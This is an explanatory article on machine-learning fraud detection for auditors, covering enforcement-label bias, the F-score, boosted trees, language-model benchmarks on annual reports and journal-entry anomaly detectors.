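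### What a model learns from enforcement cases

If false accusations are rare enough to ignore, the chance that a company gets a label is

chance of a label = chance of fraud × chance that the regulator pursues it if it happens

A model trained on enforcement cases learns the chance that a company commits fraud multiplied by the chance that the regulator pursues it. Suppose 1,000 companies have headquarters near the regulator's offices and another 1,000 are far away, with 100 frauds in each group. If the regulator pursues 60 of the nearby frauds and 20 of the distant ones, the labels will show three times as much fraud among the nearby companies. A model that can tell the groups apart will score the nearby companies higher, and testing it on companies held back from training won't expose the mistake, because the same regulator produced the test labels.

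Distance from an SEC office and the career interests of SEC lawyers influence which cases the SEC takes up, according to research cited in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, an earlier draft of the article Karpoff describes. Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024), in *Wearing out the Watchdog*, also found that an SEC office with a larger backlog is less likely to investigate a company that has restated its accounts.

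Yust gives an example of how this can mislead researchers. An earlier study concluded that companies with a Big 4 auditor commit less fraud, but Yust and his co-authors found that the SEC may simply be less likely to investigate those companies. A model trained on AAERs could therefore learn to give Big 4 clients low scores, and the largest audit firms would be running it on those same clients.

Some of the SEC's selection is useful to an auditor. *The road not taken*, a comparison of AAERs with shareholder lawsuits, found that AAER cases involve larger amounts of misreporting over longer periods, and that limited resources don't critically undermine the SEC's pursuit of the more material cases. Auditors care about large, long-running schemes, so it helps if a model learns to look for them. The selection is harmful when it depends on features such as a company's location or choice of auditor,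 which may affect whether the SEC acts without making the accounts less reliable.

SEC enforcement has also fallen. Bao and colleagues ended their sample in 2008 because, as Gow quotes them, regulators "reduced the enforcement of accounting fraud starting from around 2009". Yust reports that both SEC cases and shareholder lawsuits decreased significantly between 1998 and 2014. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* for fiscal 2022 counted 68 accounting and auditing actions, 41 of which referred to restatements or serious weaknesses in a company's controls. The fiscal 2024 edition, published in 2025, counted 45 actions, nine of which referred to either problem. Actions against US respondents fell by 56% in fiscal 2024, while those against foreign respondents rose by 18%.

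The number of SEC cases can fall even when the amount of fraud does not. SEC officials have often said they are too busy to investigate and prosecute all potential misconduct, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (2021). If the share of frauds the SEC pursues falls by half, a tool's measured precision will also fall by about half, even if the tool detects fraud just as well as before.

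### A worked example

Suppose a tool flags 60 companies and 3 of them are labelled as frauds. Its measured precision is 3 / 60 = 5%. If only a third of frauds are ever detected, and the same rate applies to the frauds the tool flags, then 9 of the 60 companies are frauds and true precision is 15%. Using the confidence interval of 24% to 45% for the detection rate, true precision would be between 11% and 21%.

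The correction to 15% is wrong if the tool has learned to recognize the kinds of fraud that tend to get caught. In the extreme case, the only frauds it flags are the sort that regulators always find, so the other 57 companies are honest and true precision is still 5%. A developer may be right that many of the tool's false alarms are undiscovered frauds, but no one can confirm that from the labels.

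Recall is even less certain. Suppose 15 companies in the whole market are labelled as frauds and the tool flagged 3 of them, for a measured recall of 20%. If a third of frauds come to light, there are really 45 frauds, 30 of them unlabelled. The tool flagged 57 companies that have no label, so it could have caught anywhere from none to all of those 30. Its true recall could therefore be anywhere from 7% (3 / 45) to 73% (33 / 45). The measured 20% is correct only if the tool is equally good at finding the frauds that regulators caught and the ones they missed.

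### Ways to get better labels

The simplest remedy is to wait. A tester in 2026 can use accounts from 2018 or earlier, because the SEC has probably already issued most of the AAERs it ever will for those years. But this shows how the tool would have worked eight years ago, under older accounting rules and against older schemes. Frauds that the SEC never pursues will also still be missing, however long the tester waits. Bao and colleagues left a gap of only 24 months between their training and test years because, they argued, a fraud takes about that long to become public. Gow objects that the model predicts AAERs, which take five years according to Bao and colleagues' own earlier figure.

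Other methods treat companies without labels as unknown instead of honest. The simplest assumes caught frauds are a random sample of all frauds. If a third are caught, it multiplies every estimated chance of fraud by three. This makes the probabilities more realistic but leaves the companies in the same order, so an auditor with time to look at 60 would look at the same 60.

Some models use one equation for the probability that a company commits fraud and another for the probability that it gets caught. Because the data show only the frauds that were caught, separating the two requires a variable that affects one probability but not the other. For instance, an unexpected fall in the share price may attract lawsuits but can't have influenced a decision to cheat two years earlier. The estimates depend on the assumption that the variable affects only one probability, and the data lack the undetected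 frauds that could test it.

A more direct approach is for experts to examine a random sample of the items the tool did not flag. For the pump maker, these are the 59,950 invoices left after the tool flagged 50. Suppose the auditor finds 7 false invoices among the 50, then examines a random 300 of the others and finds nothing wrong. She can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged invoices, or 600, are false. The tool's recall could therefore be anywhere from about 1% (7 / 607) to 100%. It would help to sample more heavily from large invoices, where misses cost more, and from invoices that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. A good forgery may also fool the reviewers. The method is rarely practical for whole companies, because each one sampled would need something close to a fraud investigation.

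Planting errors removes the uncertainty about which items are false. A tester copies a real ledger, inserts false entries, runs the tool and counts how many of them it flags. Researchers have done this with five kinds of anomaly in audit clients' ledgers. The tester can calculate the tool's exact recall on the planted entries within a day.

The result depends on how well the tester imitates a fraudster. To plant a false sale at the pump maker, she has to add the invoice, the customer's debt and the matching reduction in inventory. If she forgets the inventory, the tool may catch the sale only because the accounts are inconsistent, a mistake a competent fraudster would have avoided. Somebody other than the developer should choose what to plant, because otherwise the developer may tune the tool to those patterns. Precision on planted data is also a poor guide to precision in use, because the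 tester decides how many false entries there are, and any real fraud the tool flags counts as a false alarm.

Mishra (2026), in *ERP-RiskBench*, simulates the honest records as well. The benchmark includes 500,000 synthetic purchasing records, 2% of them altered to show one of six problems, such as duplicate invoices, purchases split to stay below an approval limit, or suspicious changes to a supplier's bank details. One test adds kinds of fraud that were absent from training, which is a sensible way to check whether a tool has only memorised the planted patterns. But simulated suppliers and staff behave as the programmer specified. Real ledgers also contain mergers, software changes and clumsy corrections, which look odd but are usually innocent, so a detector is likely to raise more false alarms on real books than on simulated ones.

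### Public datasets that say little about audits

Few companies will publish their ledgers, so researchers often test tools meant for audit on publicly available fraud data. The usual choice is a set of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. The publisher replaced most of the original details with masked numerical features to protect cardholders. Card fraud is typically committed by outsiders, and the victim often complains within weeks, whereas a manager who invents sales controls the records, and it may be years before any victim complains.

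Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, tests a payment-fraud system on the card data and on 10,000 invented company payments, and explains that no public dataset of company fraud has the features the system needs. The lack of real company data barely weakens the paper's argument, which is mainly about making records hard to tamper with. But the system's F1 score of 0.895 (F1 combines precision and recall) is not evidence of how well it would detect fraud in a company's accounts.

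PaySim, another common choice, contains simulated mobile-money transfers. The simulation draws on one month of records from a service in an African country, according to its description on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. *Harmonized Multi-Source Fraud Transaction Dataset for Benchmarking Synthetic Data Generation Methods* (Monica, 2026) combines PaySim with card data into 5,000 records, half of them fraudulent.

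Testing a tool on data in which half the companies are fraudulent makes it look more precise than it would be where fraud is rare. Kaggle's *Financial Statement Fraud Data* uses real company filings, but it contains 85 fraudulent companies and 85 others. On this dataset, a tool that catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 20% of honest companies would flag 68 frauds and 17 honest companies, a precision of 80%. Among 1,000 companies of which 20 are fraudulent, the same tool would flag 16 frauds and 196 honest companies, a precision of under 8%.

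Datasets with "audit" in the name can be worse. *Audit Data* (Hooda, 2018) contains records of 777 "firms" from the Auditor Office of India for 2015 to 2016, including 200 agriculture offices, 114 irrigation offices and 95 animal husbandry offices. The accompanying study, *Fraudulent Firm Classification*, describes them as government-funded bodies and reports 93% accuracy for its best models. But nobody had established fraud at any of them. The researchers calculated a risk score from factors such as past discrepancies and labelled the bodies with high scores "Fraud". They then trained models to predict that label from the same factors, so the 93% measures how well the models reproduced the researchers' own formula.

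Mishra's benchmark has a milder form of this problem. In its real purchasing log, a case counts as risky if the order, delivery and invoice amounts don't match or the steps happened out of sequence. Mishra then reports that mismatches between those amounts were among the most useful predictors, which is expected because they are part of the definition of a risky case.

A third dataset is supposed to describe the Big 4 audit firms from 2020 to 2025. Yuan, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Machine Learning based Enterprise Financial Audit Framework and High Risk Identification*, state that the firms provided it and report an F1 score of 0.90, but do not document its origin. *Reducing Fraud with Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2025) uses what appears to be the same data, a public file of 100 rows. The paper calls each row an audit engagement, although the average row reports 2,784 engagements and 53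 detected frauds. The data look much like random numbers, because the columns spread almost evenly between round limits, such as 5 to 100 frauds and 40 to 80 working hours a week, and nearly all are only weakly related to one another.

The paper also defines its label, "audit failure", in two incompatible ways. It reports recall above 95%, but in the test it describes in most detail, both models classified all 20 cases as failures. Seventeen were failures, so recall was 100% even though neither model had learned to tell failed audits from sound ones.

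## Models that score whole companies for misreporting

Researchers have found it much easier to study whole companies than individual ledger entries, because annual accounts are public and ledgers are not. Their models score a company on the figures in its accounts, and sometimes also on the text of its annual report. *Mapping the Evolution of Machine Learning-Based Financial Statement Fraud Detection* (Nakashima, 2026) reviews 85 articles published between 2009 and 2023. The methods became far more complicated over that period, but it is less clear that they became much better.

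### The F-score

Researchers still compare new models with the F-score, although it is now an old method. Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) built it in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* from US accounts for 1979 to 2002, with funding from the four largest audit firms. Messod Beneish's earlier M-score came from a sample that matched manipulators to other companies in the same industry and year. Dechow and colleagues wanted a score that anyone could calculate for any company, so they compared 494 misstated company-years, all from SEC enforcement cases, with all 132,967 other company-years that had the necessary data.

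The F-score is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The simplest version has seven inputs. Suppose the pump maker's total assets averaged $400 million over the year, its receivables (money owed by customers) rose by $48 million, its inventory rose by $12 million, and it took out a long-term loan.

| Input | Definition | Weight | Pump maker | Weight × value |
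|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals | Change in net assets other than cash, divided by average total assets | 0.790 | 0.08 | 0.063 |
| Receivables | Change, divided by average total assets | 2.518 | 0.12 | 0.302 |
| Inventory | Change, divided by average total assets | 1.191 | 0.03 | 0.036 |
| Soft assets | Share of assets that are neither cash nor property, plant and equipment | 1.979 | 0.65 | 1.286 |
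| Cash sales | Percentage change in sales minus the rise in receivables | 0.171 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Return on assets | Profit divided by average total assets, minus the same figure last year | −0.932 | −0.01 | 0.009 |
| New financing | 1 if the company issued shares or debt, otherwise 0 | 1.029 | 1 | 1.029 |

The last column adds up to 2.73. The formula also has a constant of −7.893, so

sum = −7.893 + 2.73 = −5.16

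probability = e^(−5.16) / (1 + e^(−5.16)) = 0.0057

F-score = 0.0057 / 0.0037 = 1.54

The 0.0037 is the base rate in the researchers' sample, so the pump maker is about one and a half times as likely as the average company to have a misstatement that the SEC pursues. Dechow and colleagues treat a score above 1 as above-normal risk, above 1.85 as substantial and above 2.45 as high. Enron's accounts for 2000 score 2.76.

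The loan adds more than three times as much to the sum as the jump in receivables that worried the auditor. Without the new financing, and with its other figures unchanged, the pump maker's score would be 0.55. Companies borrow for many good reasons, and 82.5% of those in the sample issued shares or debt in a given year. An auditor should therefore look at the inputs before reacting to the total.

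At a threshold of 1.00, the F-score catches 339 of the 494 misstatements (69%) and wrongly flags 48,282 other company-years (36%), so 0.7% of its flags are correct. At a threshold of 2.45, it catches 93 misstatements and wrongly flags 6,665 company-years, so 1.4% of its flags are correct. Dechow and colleagues point out that a miss costs an auditor more than a false alarm, because it can lead to lawsuits, penalties and a damaged reputation. But an auditor using the lower threshold would investigate 143 company-years for every misstatement found, which is worthwhile on average only if a miss costs at least 143 times as much as an investigation.

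These figures come from the same data the researchers used to set the weights. The researchers also fitted a longer version of the formula, which includes share prices, to data up to 1998 and tested it on data from 1999 to 2002. It caught 79 of 107 misstatements and wrongly flagged 38% of the other company-years, so the formula still worked reasonably well over those four years.

Misstating companies had an average F-score of about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatement, 1.9 during it and 1.0 afterwards. One explanation is that managers first use up the legal ways of making profits look better. Another is that they expand too fast and manipulate the accounts when the growth doesn't come. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) presents a model to forecast misreporting, whereas the F-score is meant to detect it in the year being scored.

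### RUSBoost

A logistic regression gives a rise in receivables the same weight in every company, whereas a decision tree can make that weight depend on the company's other figures. It sorts companies by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether receivables grew by more than 8% of assets and, only if they did, whether the company also borrowed. One small tree sorts companies only roughly, so boosting methods combine hundreds of them, each trained to correct the errors of earlier trees.

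Because fraud is so rare, a tree could be right 99.6% of the time in the F-score data by calling every company honest. RUSBoost, which is short for random undersampling with boosting, avoids this by discarding most of the honest companies each time it builds a tree. Suppose the training data has 1,000 companies, 10 of them fraudulent:

1. Give every company the same weight.
2. Keep the 10 frauds and draw 10 of the 990 honest companies at random.
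3. Fit a small tree to these 20 companies.
4. Run the tree on all 1,000. Suppose it misses 2 frauds and flags 198 honest companies, for an error rate of 20%. Its vote then has a strength of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39.
5. Multiply the weight of the 200 misjudged companies by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
6. Make a new random draw, fit another tree using the new weights, and repeat a few hundred times.
7. Score each company by adding up the votes of the trees that flag it and dividing by the total of all votes.

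In the second round, each of the two missed frauds counts four times as much as a fraud the first tree caught, so the second tree is more likely to classify them correctly. Suppose the second tree has a weighted error rate of 30%, which gives its vote a strength of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. After two rounds, a company flagged by the first tree but not the second scores 1.39 / (1.39 + 0.85) = 0.62. The full algorithm uses each tree's degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no, but is otherwise similar.

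Each tree is trained on only about 1% of the honest companies, but about 95% of those companies are drawn at least once over 300 rounds, so the method wastes less data than it seems to. A larger drawback is that half the companies in each training sample are frauds. The scores therefore aren't probabilities, and an auditor can use them only to rank companies.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, handle the rarity of fraud without resampling. One of their methods keeps every honest company in the training data and penalizes misclassifying a fraud more heavily than misclassifying an honest company. Bao and colleagues later applied RUSBoost to US accounts, but Walker disputes their results in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*.

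### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient boosting also builds trees one after another, but each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier ones left. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used versions.

Take the same 1,000 companies. The model might begin by giving each one a 1% chance of fraud. Its error is then 0.99 for a fraud and −0.01 for an honest company. The first tree sorts the companies into groups, known as leaves, that have similar errors. Suppose one leaf has 3 frauds and 97 honest companies, so its errors add up to 3 × 0.99 − 97 × 0.01 = 2.00. XGBoost calculates an adjustment for everyone in the leaf:

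adjustment = sum of errors / (sum of p(1 − p) + λ) = 2.00 / (0.99 + 1) = 1.01

Here p is each company's current estimated probability of fraud, and λ is a penalty, set to 1 in this example, that shrinks the adjustment. The adjustment is on the same scale as the sum in the F-score before that sum is converted to a probability. The model applies only a fraction of the adjustment, called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated probability of fraud for these companies rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The model then fits the next tree to the remaining errors.

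Across all the trees, XGBoost tries to minimise

prediction loss + sum over trees of (γT + ½λΣw²)

where T is the number of leaves in a tree, w is the adjustment in each leaf, and γ is the price of adding a leaf. The penalties are important when there are few frauds. Without them, a tree could notice that two fraudulent companies happened to have inventory between $41 million and $42 million, and give every other company in that range a high score.

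### Ratios or raw accounting figures

People who had studied how companies manipulate their accounts chose the F-score's inputs, which are mostly ratios and rates of change. Li and colleagues instead used raw figures from the financial statements, such as total receivables, partly because these take little work to apply to new companies.

Ratios put large and small companies on the same scale, but choosing them assumes that experts already know which comparisons are important. A model given only familiar ratios can't find a pattern that depends on a figure nobody included.

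Using raw figures assumes that the algorithm can find the useful comparisons itself. This is hard for decision trees, which split on one figure at a time. Receivables of $60 million are high for a company with $200 million in sales but ordinary for one with $600 million. To learn this, the trees need a different receivables threshold for each range of sales, and a few hundred frauds may be too few to set them all.

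Raw figures also reveal each company's size, which can affect the labels. In Dechow and colleagues' sample, the largest tenth of companies by market value accounted for 14.7% of the misstating companies and the smallest tenth for 5.1%. The researchers suggest that large companies get more attention from the press, analysts and the SEC. Company size can therefore bias a model in the same way as distance from the regulator's offices.

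Walker (2021), in *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, compared the two approaches using 112,113 US company-years, of which 939 (0.84%) had AAERs. He tested the models one year at a time from 1993 to 2012. XGBoost did better with a large set of ratios and other financial variables than with 28 raw figures. This is good evidence for keeping ratios, though the model that used them also had more inputs.

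### How much the newer methods add

Walker also ran the F-score, the M-score and other models on the same data, and none was consistently best from year to year. In the top 1% of scores, about 38 companies a year, even the models that worked usually caught only one or two cases. Over the full 20 years, the best model for the top 1% was a logistic regression using the F-score's seven inputs, with its weights updated each year. In the top 10%, XGBoost did best overall, but only by a small margin. A simple ranking by four-year sales growth did about as well as either XGBoost or the original F-score.

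The original F-score had an advantage over the growth ranking in the first ten test years, because Dechow and colleagues had set its weights using many of the same cases. An audit firm considering a complicated model should therefore ask how much better it is than sorting companies by sales growth.

Studies of Chinese companies are more favourable to machine learning, at least on some measures. *Predicting accounting fraud using imbalanced ensemble learning classifiers* (Rahman and Zhu, 2023) used 33,544 company-years from 1998 to 2017, with 12 ratios and 28 raw figures. All four boosting methods separated fraudulent from honest companies far better than logistic regression did. On average, RUSBoost beat XGBoost, as did CUSBoost, a similar method that groups similar honest companies before discarding some. *Corporate governance, fraud learning cycles, and financial fraud detection* (Li, 2025)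 used indicators of how companies are governed and found XGBoost more reliable than a neural network.

*Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) reports less encouraging results from comparing nine machine-learning models with logistic regression on 48,746 Chinese company-years from 2007 to 2022, 6,790 of them labelled as fraud. Random forest (which averages many separately built trees), LightGBM and RUSBoost had the best AUCs and F1 scores. But logistic regression and support vector machines (an older type of classifier) often had higher recall, and no machine-learning model had a precision above 0.10.

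The precision of 0.10 is hard to interpret. Fraud makes up 13.9% of the sample, so flagging companies at random should give a precision of about 0.14. Either the test data had a smaller share of fraud than the full sample, or the models' flags were worse than random, which doesn't fit well with their good AUCs. The ranking of the methods is still useful, but comparing this precision with figures from other studies would be unwise. The two larger Chinese comparisons also disagree less than they appear to, because boosted trees ranked companies better in both and only the 2025 study reports how that affected false alarms.

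International evidence is much weaker. *Fraud Risk and Audit Opinions Across Countries* (2026) applies XGBoost to companies in 34 countries from 2016 to 2024 and reports at least 99.5% accuracy on test data for a "DF-Score" modelled on the F-score. However, the model predicted whether the DF-Score was high, using the eight figures that make up the score, rather than predicting known frauds. The 99.5% therefore measures how well XGBoost reproduced a formula. The Indian audit-office data has the same problem.

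The index has other faults. It adds the eight figures without Dechow and colleagues' weights, and its values have a standard deviation of 132.51 around a mean of −0.88. The paper treats a value above 1 as a sign of fraud in one passage and of "financial integrity" in another. It also checks the scores against auditors' opinions, but the links are only marginally significant, and in one version not significant at all. None of this gives an auditor reason to expect XGBoost to find fraud in a new country.

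### Reading the annual report

A company's annual report also includes managers' explanations of its results. The pump maker's managers might write that strong demand raised sales without mentioning that distributors can return the pumps. Older text models reduce passages like this to numbers and give them to a classifier. The numbers might measure how often certain words appear, the tone, or how much of the text has changed since last year. Language models can read the passage directly and compare it with the accounts.

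In *EDINET-Bench*, Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) tested this on Japanese annual reports. They collected 6,712 amended reports, used a language model to identify those amended because of fraud, and checked the fraud cases by hand. They randomly selected other reports as the honest cases. They trained conventional models on 865 reports, then tested both these and language models on another 224, of which 122 were fraudulent. The language models received each report with instructions but no labelled examples. The table gives the AUCs for some of the models.

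| Model | Summary figures | All financial tables | Tables and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| XGBoost | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Text helped most of the language models, but not DeepSeek-V3. The conventional models got worse with more information, probably because 865 reports are too few to learn from so many inputs. With 224 test reports, the difference between the best random forest and the best language model is too small to mean much.

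The prompt may have lowered the language models' scores, because it stated that an accountant had verified the figures and included an instruction to look for non-numerical inconsistencies. The newest model in the table, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. These AUCs are therefore a poor guide to the limits of language models in December 2026. Reading a report with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $0.10 and took about 10 seconds, so an audit firm could afford to repeat the test on its own clients with a current model.

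The reasons a model gave for its decision sometimes included the good reputation of the company's audit firm. An audit firm using such a model on its own clients could therefore treat its own name as evidence that the accounts are sound. The text can also reveal which company the report belongs to, so a model's decision may reflect a past scandal in its training data. The logistic regression tended to classify larger companies as honest, the reverse of the pattern in the US enforcement data.

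*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses SEC cases to test models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families on three narrower tasks: deciding whether managers' explanation for a change in profit was correct, judging whether a passage in the report is misleading, and sorting a description of misconduct into one of five types, such as recording revenue in the wrong period or delaying expenses. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models still struggle to combine figures, wording and evidence of how the fraud worked.

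Only the second task puts the model close to an auditor's position. In the first, the model gets the corrected figures, which don't exist at the time of the audit. In the third, it gets an account of the misconduct drawn from enforcement material. Poor results on those two tasks are still informative, because the model has more information than an auditor would. All the cases come from SEC enforcement, so the test can't measure how often a model would flag an honest company.

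### What an auditor can do with a company score

An auditor can calculate a company's score before seeing its ledger, so the score is most useful for early decisions. If a prospective client has a high score, the auditor has reason to ask its managers and previous auditor harder questions before accepting it. When planning the audit, the audit firm could add a fraud specialist, assign a more experienced audit manager or test more items in the accounts that raised the score. The current year's accounts aren't finished at that stage, so the auditor has to use last year's or a draft. Last year's score may still help, since F-scores tend to be high for several years before a misstatement.

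Suppose an audit firm has 2,000 listed clients and uses the F-score with a threshold of 2.45. At the rates Dechow and colleagues found, about 7 clients would have a misstatement that the SEC pursues. The score would flag one or two of those 7, along with about 100 other clients. The firm could reasonably give each flagged company a day of a senior manager's time, but dropping them all would make little sense.

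The flags may be more accurate than this suggests, because regulators miss most fraud. If 10% of the clients are committing fraud, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for large US companies, and the F-score flags hidden frauds as often as known ones, about 38 of 128 flagged clients would be fraudulent. Nobody can use enforcement data to check whether the F-score flags hidden frauds as often, because the data include only known ones.

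A low score is a bad reason for auditors to do less work, because 155 of the 494 misstatements in Dechow and colleagues' data were in company-years that scored below 1.00.

An auditor also can't learn from a company score which account is wrong, or how. Suppose the $3 million of pumps shipped to the friendly distributor cost $2 million to make. Removing the sale from the pump maker's accounts and putting the pumps back in inventory lowers its F-score of 1.54 by only about 0.02, even though the sale is larger than the $2 million materiality threshold. Nearly all of the 1.54 comes from features an honest company could also have.

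Software can break a score down by input. For the F-score, the last column of the table gives each input's exact contribution. For boosted trees, auditors can use SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs. If receivables contribute a lot, they are a sensible place to start. But the breakdown only shows how the model calculated the score, so it can't tell auditors whether receivables raised it because of real growth, slow-paying customers or invented sales.

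In *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation*, Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) present a system that looks for unusual accounts among 11,460 sets of statements from 2,292 Indian companies and identifies the financial variables that make each one stand out. To check its results, they use language models to find critical remarks in the companies' audit reports and match the remarks to accounting categories. Because the labels come from these reports, the check can test whether the system points to the accounts that auditors criticized, but not whether it would find a misstatement the auditors missed.

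## Detectors that rank journal entries for review

An auditor can't tell from a company score which entry is wrong, so she also has to search the ledger. Every journal entry records amounts in at least two accounts. When the pump maker pays $8,000 in rent, one line adds $8,000 to rent expense and another takes $8,000 out of the bank account. Accounting software often stores the pair as a single posting, with rent as the account and the bank as the contra (opposite) account.

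### Journal entry testing and its filters

Auditors test journal entries mainly because senior managers can use them to override controls. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) states that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees.

The auditor gets the full list of entries from the company and checks that it is complete, for instance by adding up the entries on each account and comparing the totals with the balances. She then chooses criteria that fit the fraud risks she has identified, filters the list, and examines the documents behind the entries she selects. She needs a good reason to leave out entries that met her criteria. Some adjustments, such as those a group makes when it combines its subsidiaries' accounts, may never appear as journal entries, in which case a program that reads only the ledger can't score them.

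The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff paper on audits of smaller public companies, describes many failures at these steps. Some auditors never checked that the list of journal entries was complete. Others tested only some or none of the entries that met their own fraud criteria, without an adequate reason. A detector doesn't solve either problem, and a team that adds the detector's flags to its existing ones has more entries to account for.

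Typical filters select round amounts, weekend or late-night postings, entries by people who rarely post, and the largest amounts. They are easy to explain, but each uses only one or two fields, so they select many legitimate entries. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on a simulated year of 51,076 entries at a company that sells garden tools. The filters selected the 1,000 largest amounts, cash payments above €1,500, entries made ten days or more after the document date, and postings at weekends or outside working hours.

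Together they flagged all 573 anomalies the researchers had planted, along with 10,019 normal entries. Checking all 10,592 entries at ten minutes each would take about 1,765 hours. The perfect recall means little, because the researchers planted anomalies only among entries the filters select.

Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017), whose team included staff from PwC in Germany, tried neural networks on journal entries instead of fixed filters, partly because fraudsters learn to evade the filters.

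### How a detector scores an entry

The main kinds of anomaly detector differ in how they measure what is unusual.

A nearest-neighbour detector treats each posting as a point and scores it by its distance to, say, its fifth-closest neighbour. Suppose the only fields are the amount and the number of days until payment, both rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. A routine posting might have its fifth-closest neighbour 0.1 units away and score 0.1. A posting with a huge amount might have nothing within 6 units and score at least 6. The method fails when a false posting is repeated enough times. If somebody enters the same one six times, with every field identical, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero and gets the lowest possible score. A related method, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the area around a posting is with how crowded the areas around its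 neighbours are.

HBOS, the histogram-based outlier score, takes each field separately. It works out what share of postings have the same value, or a value in the same range, and adds up the results:

score = sum over fields of ln(1 / share)

Suppose 0.5% of the pump maker's postings go to wages and 40% to sales, and two clerks, Maria and Tom, each enter 30% of all postings. A wage posting by Tom scores ln(1 / 0.005) + ln(1 / 0.3) = 5.3 + 1.2 = 6.5, while a sales posting by him scores 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. A wage posting by Maria would also score 6.5, even if she had entered all the earlier ones and Tom none. ECOD, a similar method, instead uses the share of postings with a value at least as extreme.

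An isolation forest picks a field at random, splits the postings at a random value, and keeps splitting until each posting is separated from the others. It repeats this on many random samples. Postings that need fewer splits on average get higher anomaly scores. Suppose a sample has 256 postings, one for $3 million and the rest for less than $50,000. A random split on the amount falls between $50,000 and $3 million about 98% of the time, which isolates the large posting at once. An ordinary posting takes about ten splits.

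An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each posting into a few numbers and then rebuilds the posting from them. A few numbers can't hold every detail, so the network learns the combinations that occur most often. It rebuilds ordinary postings well and strange ones badly, and the score is the reconstruction error:

error = sum over fields of (original − rebuilt)²

The pump maker's journal has 400 cash purchases of machinery and a single entry that adds to machinery while recording a sale. The contra account of that entry is sales, so it has a 1 for sales and a 0 for bank. Because the network was trained on hundreds of machinery purchases paid from the bank, it might rebuild the entry with 0.1 for sales and 0.9 for bank, a squared error of 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. For an ordinary purchase, the error might be 0.001. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, finds similar structure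 but uses only weighted sums of the fields. A variational autoencoder adds some randomness to the compressed numbers during training.

### How the encoding of account codes changes the ranking

These methods need numbers as input, but an account code is only a name, so account 6825 isn't "more" than account 4210. Developers therefore have to choose how to turn the codes into usable numbers, and that choice can determine whether an entry looks unusual.

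Suppose somebody at a company with 279,975 postings a year records a $4,200 consulting fee in account 6825, which nobody has used before. The contra account is the bank, and the amount, user and date are ordinary.

One-hot encoding gives every account its own column, with a 1 for postings that use the account and a 0 for the rest. Account 6825 has only one posting, a consulting fee, so its column has a single 1. PCA software usually divides each column by its standard deviation, which turns that 1 into √279,974, or about 529. For an account with 10,000 postings, the same calculation gives about 5. The consulting fee therefore ranks almost at the top of the review list.

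A nearest-neighbour detector that uses the same columns without rescaling them will rank the fee much lower. The fee differs by 1 in two columns from an otherwise identical posting to another account, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. Any posting whose amount is several standard deviations from its neighbours' amounts will rank above the fee.

The unused code may instead be on the other side of the entry, as the contra account. Contra accounts can include individual customers and suppliers, so there may be thousands of them, and developers often avoid making a column for each. They can instead replace each code with the number of times it appears, which is 1 for the new code. Every supplier the company paid only once that year also gets a 1, so the detector can't distinguish the new code from those suppliers' codes.

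A third option is an embedding, a short list of numbers that a network learns for each code. Codes that appear in similar postings tend to get similar numbers, but an unused account doesn't have its own column to make it stand out.

### Nine detectors on four real ledgers

*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) reports the largest test so far to separate results by type of anomaly. The researchers obtained one year of anonymised postings from each of four clients of DATEV, a German supplier of accounting software. The ledgers had between 3,461 and 279,975 postings. In the main test, the researchers altered 1.5% of the postings in each ledger to create five types of anomaly.

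| Type | What the researchers changed | Number in the largest ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme amount | Set far above nearly all real amounts | 1,680 |
| Extreme payment period | Set far above nearly all real periods | 840 |
| Unseen contra account | Replaced with a code used nowhere else | 336 |
| Unseen account | Replaced with a code used nowhere else | 336 |
| Unusual account pair | Two familiar accounts that never occur together | 1,008 |

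All nine detectors ran with settings fixed in advance, without tuning on labels that show which postings were planted, because an auditor wouldn't have such labels. The next table gives the average number of planted anomalies among each detector's 100 highest-scoring postings. A random selection of 100 postings would contain 1.5 on average.

| Detector | 3,461 postings | 5,080 postings | 17,505 postings | 279,975 postings |
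|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 40 | 29 | 42 | 34 |
| Autoencoder | 38 | 22 | 23 | 98 |
| Variational autoencoder | 39 | 16 | 24 | 98 |
| PCA | 32 | 15 | 22 | 98 |
| Autoencoder with embeddings | 12 | 19 | 23 | 27 |
| ECOD | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| HBOS | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Isolation forest | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Local outlier factor | 6 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Highest possible | 52 | 76 | 100 | 100 |

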